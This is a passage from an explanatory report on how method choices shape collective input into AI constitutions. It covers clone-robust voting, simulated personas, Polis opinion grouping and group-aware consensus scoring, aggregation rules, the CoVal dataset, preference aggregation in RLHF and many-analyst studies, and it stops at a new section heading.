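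Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes the result, except that the remaining clone may win in its place. Instant-runoff voting has this property, as do two rules based on head-to-head majorities, Ranked Pairs and Schulze. But real options are rarely clones, because a few voters will usually rank another option between them.

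Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, used the share of voters who separate two options to measure how far the pair is from being clones. He proved that with four or more options, none of the three rules is independent of approximate clones, however small that share is. Even if only one voter in a thousand separates the pair, removing one of the two options can change the winner in a way that independence forbids.

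The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. Delemazure also removed approximate clones from real data on Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure skating. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner, especially under the three rules above. Organizers who use one of those rules can probably worry less about duplicates, but they can't rule out an effect without checking.

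Merging duplicates before counting only partly solves the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that combining the data works for exact clones but can't make the standard training method robust to approximate ones, such as two responses that differ by a synonym. Someone still has to decide how similar two options must be to be merged. Even after the manual merging in Collective Constitutional AI, the final list has separate principles for choosing the response that is "as truthful as possible" and the one that is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible".

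Duplicate statements on Polis don't split the vote, because agreeing with one doesn't stop a person from agreeing with another. But they do use up some of the 30 or 40 votes each person casts. If organizers adopt a fixed number of statements, duplicates can also push other ideas off the list. Collective Constitutional AI largely avoided this by counting distinct ideas instead of statements.

### Can simulated participants write the options?

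Testing other seeds or moderation policies requires new participants, which is expensive. A researcher could instead simulate the participants with language models and rerun the writing stage hundreds of times.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 368 personas, which are simulated people, with backgrounds based on US demographics. They ran 1,000 deliberations about rules for swarms of AI agents. In each one, AI agents interviewed five personas and then argued on their behalf while another model drafted the rules. The researchers varied the starting information, as an organizer might vary the seeds. Half of the groups received a list of tools the swarm could use, and half received a specific setting such as logistics or laboratory research.

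Of the 1,000 final policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Only 35 protected agents that report problems, and only ten set a penalty for false reports or sabotage. If the groups had been made up of real people, this would suggest that the approval rule hardly depends on who takes part, while the rarer rules depend on chance or on the information supplied. The counts combine all the conditions, so they don't show how much the starting information mattered.

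Who took part did make some difference. Personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, compared with 69% of policies from groups they had not joined. But the high figure for other groups and the 916 policies that required human approval may partly reflect tendencies the models share. The agents agreed so readily that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues don't intend the personas as accurate forecasts of human behavior, and the experiment had no human group to compare them with.

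In a second experiment, agents with personas had to divide a budget among four priorities, which produced more disagreement. Agents had more influence on the final budget if their personas called for longer messages, less cooperation or preferences stated in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models.

In a follow-up with only Gemini models, a group's final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to the preferences of its own personas than other groups' budgets were. Adding a single line to the instructions that told an agent to state its persona's preferences in numbers brought the budget 2.5 points closer, about 40% of the effect of being represented in the group at all.

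Simulated survey answers depend on the researcher's settings too. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used data from 85 people who had completed two scales, one on racial preferences and one on whether the world is just. He simulated the same people with 252 combinations of model, randomness or reasoning setting, demographic detail and question format. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations.

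Small changes to the settings mattered. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Making the model's output more random changed the correlation to −0.18, and making it less random changed it to 0.00. Combinations that did well on one measure, such as ranking people correctly, often did badly on another. Researchers therefore can't assume that the best settings for one task will work on the next.

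Part of the spread reflects the difficulty of predicting the correlation with so few people. Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations, so the typical simulation was nearly as accurate as half of the human sample. But the settings that did best used little or no demographic information, which is awkward for a method meant to represent particular kinds of people.

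In a second study, Cummins reran part of a well-known 2023 paper that had reported good matches between simulated and real survey answers. Across 66 combinations of settings, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have called the simulation a success or a failure depending on the settings. The models in the first study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a researcher would have to show this for the specific task.

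For option generation, the researcher could give simulated participants the original 21 seeds under many settings and check whether they write statements like those real people submitted. Only settings that pass would be worth trying with other seeds. Even a good match should be treated with some caution, because the Collective Constitutional AI statements have been online for years and a model may have seen them in training.

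## How much does the grouping of participants change the result?

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies agreement rates across opinion groups, so a statement's score depends on how the software groups participants. Polis forms the groups in several steps, each with reasonable alternatives. An analyst can test most of these alternatives by re-analyzing the stored votes.

### From votes to groups

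Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which some of them developed. It starts with a table of everyone's votes, in which an agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

Polis groups only people who voted on at least seven statements or on every statement available to them. It leaves out the rest because they would clump together in the middle of the opinion map. Small and colleagues call the minimum of seven "somewhat arbitrary", and it can exclude many people. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff found that at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few people returned for a second. Excluded people belong to no group, so GAC ignores their votes. An analyst could try a lower minimum, or keep everyone and give less weight to people with few votes.

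Most of the remaining table is blank, and Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) instead uses matrix factorization, which estimates a few underlying tendencies that explain the votes cast and predicts the missing votes from them.

*Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (2020) also presents a way to group people without filling in the blanks first, by modeling the missing votes while forming the groups. With three groups, the method roughly separated the French National Assembly into the left-wing opposition, the right-wing opposition and the government's supporters. Because it assumes that a missing vote can be related to a person's opinion, it suits a parliament, where members may stay away on purpose, better than Polis, where most blanks only mean that the person never saw the statement.

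Next, Polis maps the participants with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the two directions along which people's votes vary most and gives each person a position on both. Filling blanks with averages pulls people with few votes toward the center, so Polis pushes them outward by multiplying their position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the center as before. Small and colleagues added the square root because their tests suggested that C/Cₚ alone pushed people too far out.

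They also reported a bug that counted removed statements as ones the person had voted on. In heavily moderated conversations this nearly disabled the correction, so moderators could affect the groups without knowing it.

PCA works best with continuous measurements, but votes take only three values. *XPCA* (2018) extends PCA to data that include discrete values and tests the method on US Senate votes from 1989 to 2017, with 63% of the entries missing. The two methods fit the votes used for fitting about equally well, but ordinary PCA was much worse at predicting votes held back for testing. XPCA's advantage was clearest with more dimensions, so it might matter less for Polis, which uses two.

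Polis then uses k-means clustering to group people who are close together on the map. The algorithm starts with *k* centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To save computation, Polis first forms 100 small clusters and then combines them into two, three, four or five groups. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) doesn't need a map. It builds a network from the similarity of people's answers and looks for tightly connected communities, though its success depends on the algorithm used to find them.

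Polis still has to choose the number of groups. It uses the silhouette coefficient, which compares a person's average distance *a* to members of their own group with the average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette value near 1 means that the person clearly belongs to their group. Polis uses the number of groups with the best silhouette, but switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing. An analyst could instead fix the number in advance, or choose the one that best predicts hidden votes.

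Organizers can also define the groups themselves, and the Computational Democracy Project suggests using answers to a few hand-picked statements. This gives organizers a lot of influence over the result. In Collective Constitutional AI, the statement putting the common good above individual rights had a GAC of 0.354. If the organizers had defined the two groups by whether people agreed with it, its GAC would have been close to zero.

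Participants can also be grouped by demographics. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process for writing guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, wars and vaccines. Support was measured by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Overall support for the three policies was 75 to 81%, and the lowest support in any demographic group was 70 to 75%. These groups don't change as votes come in, but they may miss a minority that is spread across all of them. Clustering instead groups people by how they vote, whatever their background.

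### Why a rerun can find different groups

Gelauff recomputed the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from the final votes, using the same range of two to five groups. The result matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine.

| Opinion groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
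| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The difference comes from how Polis updates its results while people are still voting. Each update starts with the previous map and group centers, along with a running count toward changing the number of groups. K-means often settles on an arrangement close to its starting point, even if a better one exists. Two conversations with identical final votes could end up with different groups because the votes arrived in a different order. This may also explain why most of the changes were toward more groups. A conversation that starts with a few people in two groups may stay at two even when a fresh calculation would find more. Gelauff did not test this explanation and doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are more accurate.

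Outsiders can't replay the updates, because the exported data don't include the intermediate states or when Polis computed them. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups but could not do so "in any meaningful way". The export does list each person's final group, so an analyst can check the GAC scores but not how Polis formed the groups.

Polis leaves out removed statements when it forms groups, so an analyst who recalculates the groups has to take the votes on those statements out of the export. Under strict moderation, Polis also leaves out statements that the organizers never approved or rejected, about one in six participant statements in Gelauff's data. Polis Community's *Red Dwarf*, an independent library for analyzing Polis data, relies on the user to specify whether moderation was strict because it can't detect this from the export. A user who wrongly specifies strict moderation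 would discard votes that Polis used to form the groups.

Polis begins its first PCA calculation at a random point. Gelauff also tried six random starting points in each of 180 conversations, and the groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases. The random starting point therefore hardly matters, but this doesn't establish that the groups are reproducible, because the test doesn't cover the order in which votes arrived or the timing of the updates.

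### Two groups don't mean a divided public

Polis never puts all participants in a single group. It tries only two to five groups, and the silhouette coefficient can't be calculated without a second group for comparison. Even if participants broadly agreed, the software would split them into two groups based on small differences.

In their blog post about Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues reported a high degree of consensus, "though Polis did identify two separate opinion groups". Polis would have reported at least two groups regardless of how much participants agreed, so the "though" wrongly suggests that the two groups are evidence against consensus.

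The full paper's polarization index, which doesn't use groups, is a better measure. It equals 1 minus the difference between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed, so it is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, so the two shares were at least 75 percentage points apart on half of the statements. This supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that participants mostly agreed, though the index could miss a small group that often dissents.

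### How the number of groups affects a score

The table shows how GAC falls for two constructed statements as the number of groups rises. The first statement has 90% agreement in every group. The second has 60 votes, all agreeing, split equally among the groups, and its scores include Polis's correction for small numbers of votes.

| Number of groups | GAC with 90% agreement in every group | GAC with 60 votes, all in agreement |
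|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.785 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.690 |

At a fixed cutoff of 0.723, the first statement passes with two or three groups and fails with four or five. The second fails with five groups, although nobody voted against it. The correction lowers each group's rate only slightly, but the reductions compound into a large one when five rates are multiplied. Small conversations are especially affected. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project, in which Polis reported five groups among 104 online voters. That is about 21 people per group, and many may not have voted on a given statement.

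Collective Constitutional AI selected a set number of ideas, so more groups would have lowered the scores without shortening the list. More groups could shorten the list if another organizer adopted 0.723 as a standard, or used one cutoff for several communities. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since used GAC to write constitutions with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning from long prison terms. CIP's *Community Models* describes the rule as requiring high support in every group. If that meant a fixed GAC score, communities with more reported groups would face a stricter test.

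Selecting statements by rank instead of score avoids the problem. Another solution is to use the geometric mean, which is the *k*-th root of the GAC, where *k* is the number of groups. A statement with 90% agreement in every group then scores 0.90 regardless of the number of groups. The correction for small numbers still has some effect, but a much smaller one. The 0.723 cutoff becomes about 0.85. For any one grouping, the geometric mean ranks the statements exactly as GAC does.

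Neither solution prevents ranks from changing. In another constructed example, two groups of 50 people vote on statements X and Y. An analyst then splits the second group into two groups of 25.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | GAC, two groups | Group 2 after the split | GAC, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 1.00 and 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Statement Y | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.706 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.593 |

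X ranks first with two groups, and Y ranks first with three. The split shows that a quarter of the participants are much less keen on X than the average of 0.80 suggests. The geometric mean also puts X first with two groups (0.849 to 0.840) and Y first with three (0.840 to 0.814).

Splitting a group can change how statements rank even when the two halves have identical opinions. Suppose each statement's score is the product of its agreement rates across groups. One statement has 90% agreement in the first group and 60% in the second, and another has 75% in both. The second statement ranks higher, 0.563 to 0.540. If the analyst splits the first group into two such halves, the first statement ranks higher, 0.486 to 0.422, because that group's opinion now counts twice.

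Using the lowest agreement rate among the groups would avoid this double counting. In the Polis data analyzed in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which had two groups per topic, the lowest rate closely tracked the product. The match could be weaker with five groups, because the product depends on every group's rate, not just the lowest.

### Can grouping be made fair?

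GAC is supposed to protect minorities, but it does so reliably only when they have their own group, and k-means may not give a small minority one. Suppose the map is a single line with 50 people at position 0, 45 at position 4 and five at position 9, and k-means is set to find two groups. It is designed to minimize the total squared distance between people and the center of their group. Putting the five with the 45 gives a total of 112.5, while giving them their own group and merging everyone else gives 379, so the five join the 45. If the five reject a statement that everyone else agrees with, agreement in their group is still 90% and the GAC is 0.90. The GAC would be zero if the five had their own group.

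Grossi (2026) argues in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that algorithms for public deliberation should meet democratic standards as well as statistical ones, and criticizes three of Polis's steps. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. More accurate predictions would reduce the errors, but wouldn't fully answer that objection. PCA was not designed for this kind of data, and it minimizes the total loss of information regardless of whose opinions the map distorts most. K-means can leave some people far from the center of the group that is meant to represent them.

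Grossi proposes adding fairness requirements to the last two steps. The software would look for the map that loses the least information while representing participants fairly, and would choose the groups in a similar way. Researchers have already developed fair clustering algorithms and applied a similar approach to rankings, but Grossi presents the versions for deliberation as open problems and doesn't test them on real conversations.

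The Polis developers don't think any one way of finding groups is right. In the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, they acknowledge that k-means can detect only a limited range of patterns, but value it for being fairly predictable and easy to interpret. They are studying newer methods and want a framework for judging the tradeoffs before they change the live software.

The simplicity of k-means is an advantage when participants can see the groups while they vote. But k-means is only part of the system, and groups that also depend on the history of a conversation are less predictable. Grossi objects to using large language models for important democratic decisions partly because nobody can replicate their computations in practice. The same objection applies to Polis groups that outsiders can't reproduce. Organizers could keep k-means and largely fix this by clustering the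 final votes once, after voting closes, and publishing the code. Gelauff also recommends that organizers run their own analysis after voting closes.

Fairness requirements would still leave choices. If three equally large blocs disagree and the software reports two groups, at least one bloc must share a group with another or be split. Researchers also define fairness in several ways, and each definition could produce different groups. Grossi accepts that there is no unique answer and wants designers to state which one they chose. A multiverse analysis would include the fair methods alongside k-means.

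### Does regrouping change the list?

Nobody appears to have measured how often regrouping participants changes which statements organizers select. Gelauff's comparison covers only the number of groups, which changed in 42 of 112 conversations (38%). The selected statements could change more or less often, because two analyses can produce the same number of groups with different members, or different numbers of groups that still lead to the same selection.

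An analyst can show that some statements are safe without rerunning the clustering. Suppose a share *d* of the people who voted on a statement did not agree with it, and every group contains at least a share *w* of those voters. The worst case is that all the people who did not agree are in the smallest group. As long as *d* is smaller than *w*, this gives a lower limit (ignoring the correction for small numbers):

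GAC ≥ 1 − d/w

If 5% of voters did not agree with a statement and every group has at least a fifth of the voters, the statement's GAC is at least 0.75, so it would clear a cutoff of 0.723 under any such grouping. If 10% did not agree, the GAC could be as low as 0.50, and the analyst has to try the groupings to find out whether the statement clears the cutoff.

An analyst could test the effect of grouping directly with the published votes from Collective Constitutional AI by forming two, three, four and five groups, filling in the missing votes in different ways, and selecting the same number of statements each time. The selected ideas might change less than the selected statements, because participants often expressed the same idea in several statements. Gelauff plans to release the data behind *It Takes Three to Converse*, which would allow the same test on many more conversations.

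## How much does the aggregation rule change the result?

After organizers choose opinion groups, they still need a rule for combining the votes. Overall approval and group-aware consensus (GAC) can rank the same statements differently. But organizers usually need a whole list of statements, and a list can have faults that no single statement has. For example, every statement on it may be popular even though a large minority agrees with none of them.

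### What each rule measures

GAC and Remesh's rule, which ranks statements by their lowest support in any group, often give similar rankings. They can differ because, under GAC, strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in another. For example, a statement with 95% agreement in one group and 60% in another ranks above a statement with 70% in both under GAC (0.57 to 0.49), but below it under Remesh's rule (60% to 70%).

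Overall approval, GAC and lowest group support all score statements one at a time and take the best. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list based on overall approval may contain only the first set, as *Representation with Incomplete Votes* points out. Proportional rules avoid this by choosing the list as a whole. In proportional approval voting, a person who approves *j* statements on a list adds this amount to the list's score:

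1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

The rule selects the list with the highest total score. A person's second approved statement on the list adds half as much to the score as their first, so the rule favors statements approved by people who have no approved statement on the list yet.

In a constructed example, 100 people vote on nine statements and the organizers adopt three. A bloc of 60 people approves A, B and C, and a bloc of 40 approves D, E and F. The same 55 people, made up of 55% of each bloc, approve X, Y and Z.

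| Rule | What it measures | Statements adopted | People who approve none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | Number of supporters | A, B, C | 40 |
| GAC | Support across groups, multiplied | X, Y, Z | 45 |
| Lowest group support | Support in the least favorable group | X, Y, Z | 45 |
| Proportional approval voting | How well the list covers different people | Two of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | 0 |

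The list A, B, D scores 60 × 1.5 + 40 × 1 = 130 under the proportional rule. The list A, B, C scores 110, and X, Y, Z scores about 101.

Nobody in the example approves both A and D, and the two might contradict each other. A could be "The AI should share its opinion when asked" and D "The AI should never share its opinion". A report to policymakers could include both, because the public is divided, but a constitution with both would give the grader model conflicting instructions. Proportional selection is therefore better for describing opinions than for writing rules, unless someone removes the contradictions afterward.

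Proportional selection also requires more information. The other rules use only each statement's approval rate, overall or by group, while a proportional rule also depends on which statements the *same* people approve. The average participant in Collective Constitutional AI voted on 12 to 14% of the statements, so if the statements people saw were random, only about 14 to 20 people voted on both statements in any given pair. Applying a proportional rule to those votes would rely heavily on predictions of the missing ones, so the prediction method could matter much more than it does under overall approval.

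*Representation with Incomplete Votes* shows that incomplete votes can make it hard to meet even a minimum standard called justified representation. A list of *k* statements chosen for *n* participants meets this standard if, whenever at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves something on the list. For some list lengths, methods that decide in advance which statements to ask about together need a very large number of questions to meet the standard reliably. That number grows at least as fast as the 11th power of the total number of statements, even if the whole population answers every question. Methods that use earlier votes to decide what to ask next need far fewer. Organizers who want a proportional list may therefore have to change how they collect votes, which they can't do once voting has closed.

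### When the rules disagree

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compares these kinds of rules on real votes from Remesh discussions about protests, with 105 to 307 US participants per question. On four of the six questions, even choosing five opinions at random left fewer than 5% of participants without an opinion they approved of. On the other two, random selection left more than 20% without one.

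On those two divisive questions, choosing the most approved opinions left out about as many people as choosing at random, or more. Ranking opinions by their support in the least favorable political group left out fewer, and proportional rules generally left out the fewest when the list had only two or three opinions. Proportional rules also reduced consensus very little, since the most broadly acceptable opinion on a proportional list had about as much support in the least favorable group as the most broadly acceptable one on the list of most approved opinions.

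No rule came first on every measure, partly because each measure had a rule in the comparison designed to do well on it. The lowest-group-support rule, for example, came first on consensus because the consensus measure is based on the lowest support in any group. The study is more useful for showing the size of the tradeoffs than for naming a best rule. Many of the votes were predictions from Remesh's model, but the findings held on complete votes from a virtual UK citizens' assembly.

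Public constitutions may be closer to the four easier questions. In the Polis data in *It Takes Three to Converse*, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author drew more agreement than disagreement. Collective Constitutional AI adopted 75 principles, mostly from statements with roughly 85% agreement or more in each group. Almost every participant must have agreed with some of them, so the list very probably meets the standard of justified representation even though the organizers used GAC. The aggregation rule could still decide which statements near the cutoff get in, and it would matter more for a short list or more divisive topics.

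### Which summary makes people feel represented?

A person can approve something on a list and still feel that it misses their main concern. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, asked people about this in a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how well summaries of an online discussion represented their concerns. Three algorithms produced the summaries:

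- Polis's existing method, which is based on clustering
- a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which tries to cover all perspectives
- a method from abstract argumentation, a formal way of representing which arguments conflict, which tries to keep the comments within each perspective consistent

*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) describes an argumentation method that uses people's approvals to pick several viewpoints, each free of internal contradictions. This could help with statements A and D by putting them in separate viewpoints instead of one contradictory list. Someone would still have to choose a viewpoint before training a model.

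People consistently felt better represented by the social-choice summaries than by Polis's. The thesis's abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it is evidence of the direction of the difference but not of whether organizers would notice it in practice. Venkat also cautions that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real deliberations.

The trial is evidence about whether participants felt represented, not about which summary was correct. Participants know their own concerns but usually can't tell whether a summary describes everyone else's accurately. For example, a summary that gives equal space to a view held by 60% of people and one held by 5% might satisfy more people while misleading a policymaker about how common each view is. Venkat compared summaries of a discussion, and people might judge a constitution selected by GAC differently.

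### Keeping conflicts or pruning them

Hitzig and colleagues had to deal with contradictory wishes when they built OpenAI's CoVal dataset. The data came from a study that OpenAI also used in 2025 to revise its specification for model behavior. About 1,000 participants each saw up to 20 prompts, such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?" For each prompt, they ranked four responses and rated six ready-made criteria, plus any they wrote themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Language models then filtered out unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

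The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, including contradictory ones. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. To make the core version, Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to rewrite the criteria in positive form, merge similar ones and select up to four that were highly rated and compatible. The core version for this prompt includes neither criterion about religion.

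The two versions have different scoring rules. A response's core score is the share of criteria it satisfies, so meeting three out of four gives 0.75. In the full version, each satisfied criterion contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives criteria with more raters extra weight, but with diminishing returns. This matters because only the author rated each write-in criterion. Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 6, and one person gives their own criterion a 10. The balance between them depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of raters:

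| Weight for number of raters | Criterion rated 6 by 16 people | Criterion rated 10 by its author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 |
| Fourth root (used in CoVal) | 12 | 10 |
| Square root | 24 | 10 |
| Full number | 96 | 10 |

The full version's score also hides some of the disagreement that the dataset preserves. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the mean is zero and the criterion has no effect, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

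To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, about 70% of whom had taken part in the original study, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three responses: the crowd's earlier favorite, a rewrite meant to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The researchers averaged each response's position in people's rankings to get one crowd ranking per prompt. This gives the same order as a Borda count, so the benchmark has its own aggregation rule.

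The full version matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs of responses and the core version on 76%. Both predicted an individual's choice a little over 60% of the time.

Since the two versions agreed on about 90% of pairs, both must have matched the crowd on roughly 70% and both contradicted it on roughly 20%, ignoring ties, and they split on the other 10%. Each prompt had three pairs, so the two versions would have ordered the responses differently on about 10% to 30% of prompts. This is still close agreement, but less close than it may seem from the 90% figure.

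The agreement also doesn't show that the two versions reward the same things. A missing criterion can change a ranking only if the responses differ on it, and the three responses here were closely related. If none of the Senegal responses mentioned Islam, removing the criterion about Islamic context would not have affected the test, but the removal could have a large effect on a model trained to satisfy the rubric. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, because it keeps the highest-rated criteria.

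The appendix adds a comparison using the original four responses per prompt, whose scores varied more widely. On these, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the later ones because the responses differ. Still, the full version's small lead suggests that the near-tie may depend on which responses people rank. The researchers didn't test other scoring rules in the appendix, but they released the ratings partly so that others could.

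At least one conclusion held under both scoring rules: OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, scored higher than the corresponding chat models. Two specifications are too few to call this result robust, but other researchers could check it under different weights.

### The aggregation rule inside preference training

Developers also combine people's preferences when they train models, often without choosing a rule explicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, they train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each response a single score, as if all the comparisons came from one person.

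Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. The usual reward model learns to score the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The effect of this gap on the AI system's behavior depends on β, the strength of a penalty that keeps the system close to its earlier behavior. If both answers were equally likely at first, training pushes the odds of a short answer toward 1.5^(1/β). The system gives the short answer 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A technical setting therefore determines how often the system gives the answer the minority prefers, and the system doesn't learn who wants which answer at either value.

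Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of several such choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender on toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven small models on different versions of the data. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' output, after finding that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

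The study compared five ways to handle disagreement among raters, three rating scales and two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model generate a group of responses and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the same models before training.

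| Choice | Results | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of disagreement | All ratings −0.242; average −0.229; majority vote −0.158; one rater only −0.146; unanimous ratings only −0.039 | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO −0.159; GRPO −0.020 | 0.139 |
| Rating scale | Five points −0.242; three points −0.225; two points −0.198 | 0.044 |

How disagreement was handled produced the largest gap, but only because one option kept just the unanimous ratings. That option discards about 85% of the responses, so the models may have improved less because they had less to learn from. Without it, the gap falls to 0.096 and the training method has the largest effect. The training method also has the largest relative effect, since DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO.

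How developers processed the ratings affected the models' toxicity more than whether the raters were women or men. Models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's.

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. However, averaging the ratings did almost as well, and an average doesn't show the model that people disagreed. The advantage over majority voting may come mainly from counting every rating, including how strongly each person felt.

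The experiments also varied one choice at a time, so they can't show whether, for instance, the best way to handle disagreement would differ under GRPO. Lower toxicity is a limited test of an aggregation rule, because a model could become less toxic than the raters asked for and still be scored as improved.

### Can axioms narrow the choice?

Some researchers want to decide which voting rules are acceptable by using axioms, which are formal conditions a rule should satisfy. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* for doing this throughout AI development, from data collection to training. They observe that developers usually combine people's preferences implicitly or not at all. Axioms would give critics a clear standard for judging what developers do.

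An axiom can also be easier to debate than a formula. Few people have an opinion about multiplying approval rates, but many could say whether a third of the participants should ever end up with nothing. The axiom of justified representation roughly expresses this concern. In the example with nine statements and three places, a group needs at least 34 people to qualify. Overall approval fails the test because the 40 people who approve D get nothing. GAC passes only because the 27 people it leaves out in the larger bloc are too few to qualify. If X, Y and Z had 40% support in each bloc instead of 55%, GAC would still select them, but it would fail because it would leave out 36 people who all approve A.

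However, accepting this axiom involves a political judgment that a list should have something for every sufficiently large group that agrees on a statement. Someone who thinks a rule for a widely used chatbot should need support from every group could reasonably reject the axiom, and so could someone who thinks the majority should decide. Even when a proof shows that two axioms are incompatible, choosing which one to give up requires the same kind of judgment.

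Even people who accept an axiom may disagree about how strong it should be. When organizers select seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy justified representation, so the axiom does not constrain the other five. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* therefore also uses a stricter version that requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people.

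Bachmann and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think the weight given to different stakeholder groups should itself be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council advised by experts. They also don't claim that voting theory can replace other kinds of democratic governance.

The two views are compatible if organizers first decide what the list is for. If it is meant to summarize a divided public, they have good reason to exclude rules that can leave a large group unrepresented. If it will serve as instructions for a model, they may care more about consistency and broad acceptance. They can then use axioms to eliminate rules that don't fit the purpose and include the rest in a multiverse analysis. Organizers should choose the axioms, like other parts of the method, before they see the votes.

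## What happens when independent analysts handle the same input?

In a multiverse analysis, one team usually lists the alternatives, so any choice that team doesn't think of goes untested. A many-analyst study gives several teams the same data and question, has them work independently, and compares their answers. This shows which choices competent people make in practice, including some that a single team would have missed.

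### Twenty-nine teams and a question about soccer

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 professional players in four European countries and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers.

Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and red cards, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. This range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the three most extreme estimates were very imprecise. The other 26 lay between 0.96 and 1.71.

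The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. A single team planning a multiverse might have listed most of these variables but could easily have missed a problem that emerged only when the teams compared results. Ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league, and one team leader noticed that these controls might explain some of the nonsignificant results. The data gave each player's club and league at a single point in time, but most players had collected their red cards over many seasons. The coordinators let the ten teams decide whether to keep the controls. One coauthor strongly disagreed, arguing that so many players move every year that using these controls was a mistake.

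Silberzahn and colleagues found no easy explanation for the spread in the teams' estimates. Team leaders' prior beliefs were not significantly related to their results. Teams with more statistical expertise varied about as much as the others, and analyses that peers rated highly gave estimates similar to those of lower-rated ones. Organizers therefore can't assume that better analysts would eliminate this kind of variation.

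### Seventy-three teams and immigration

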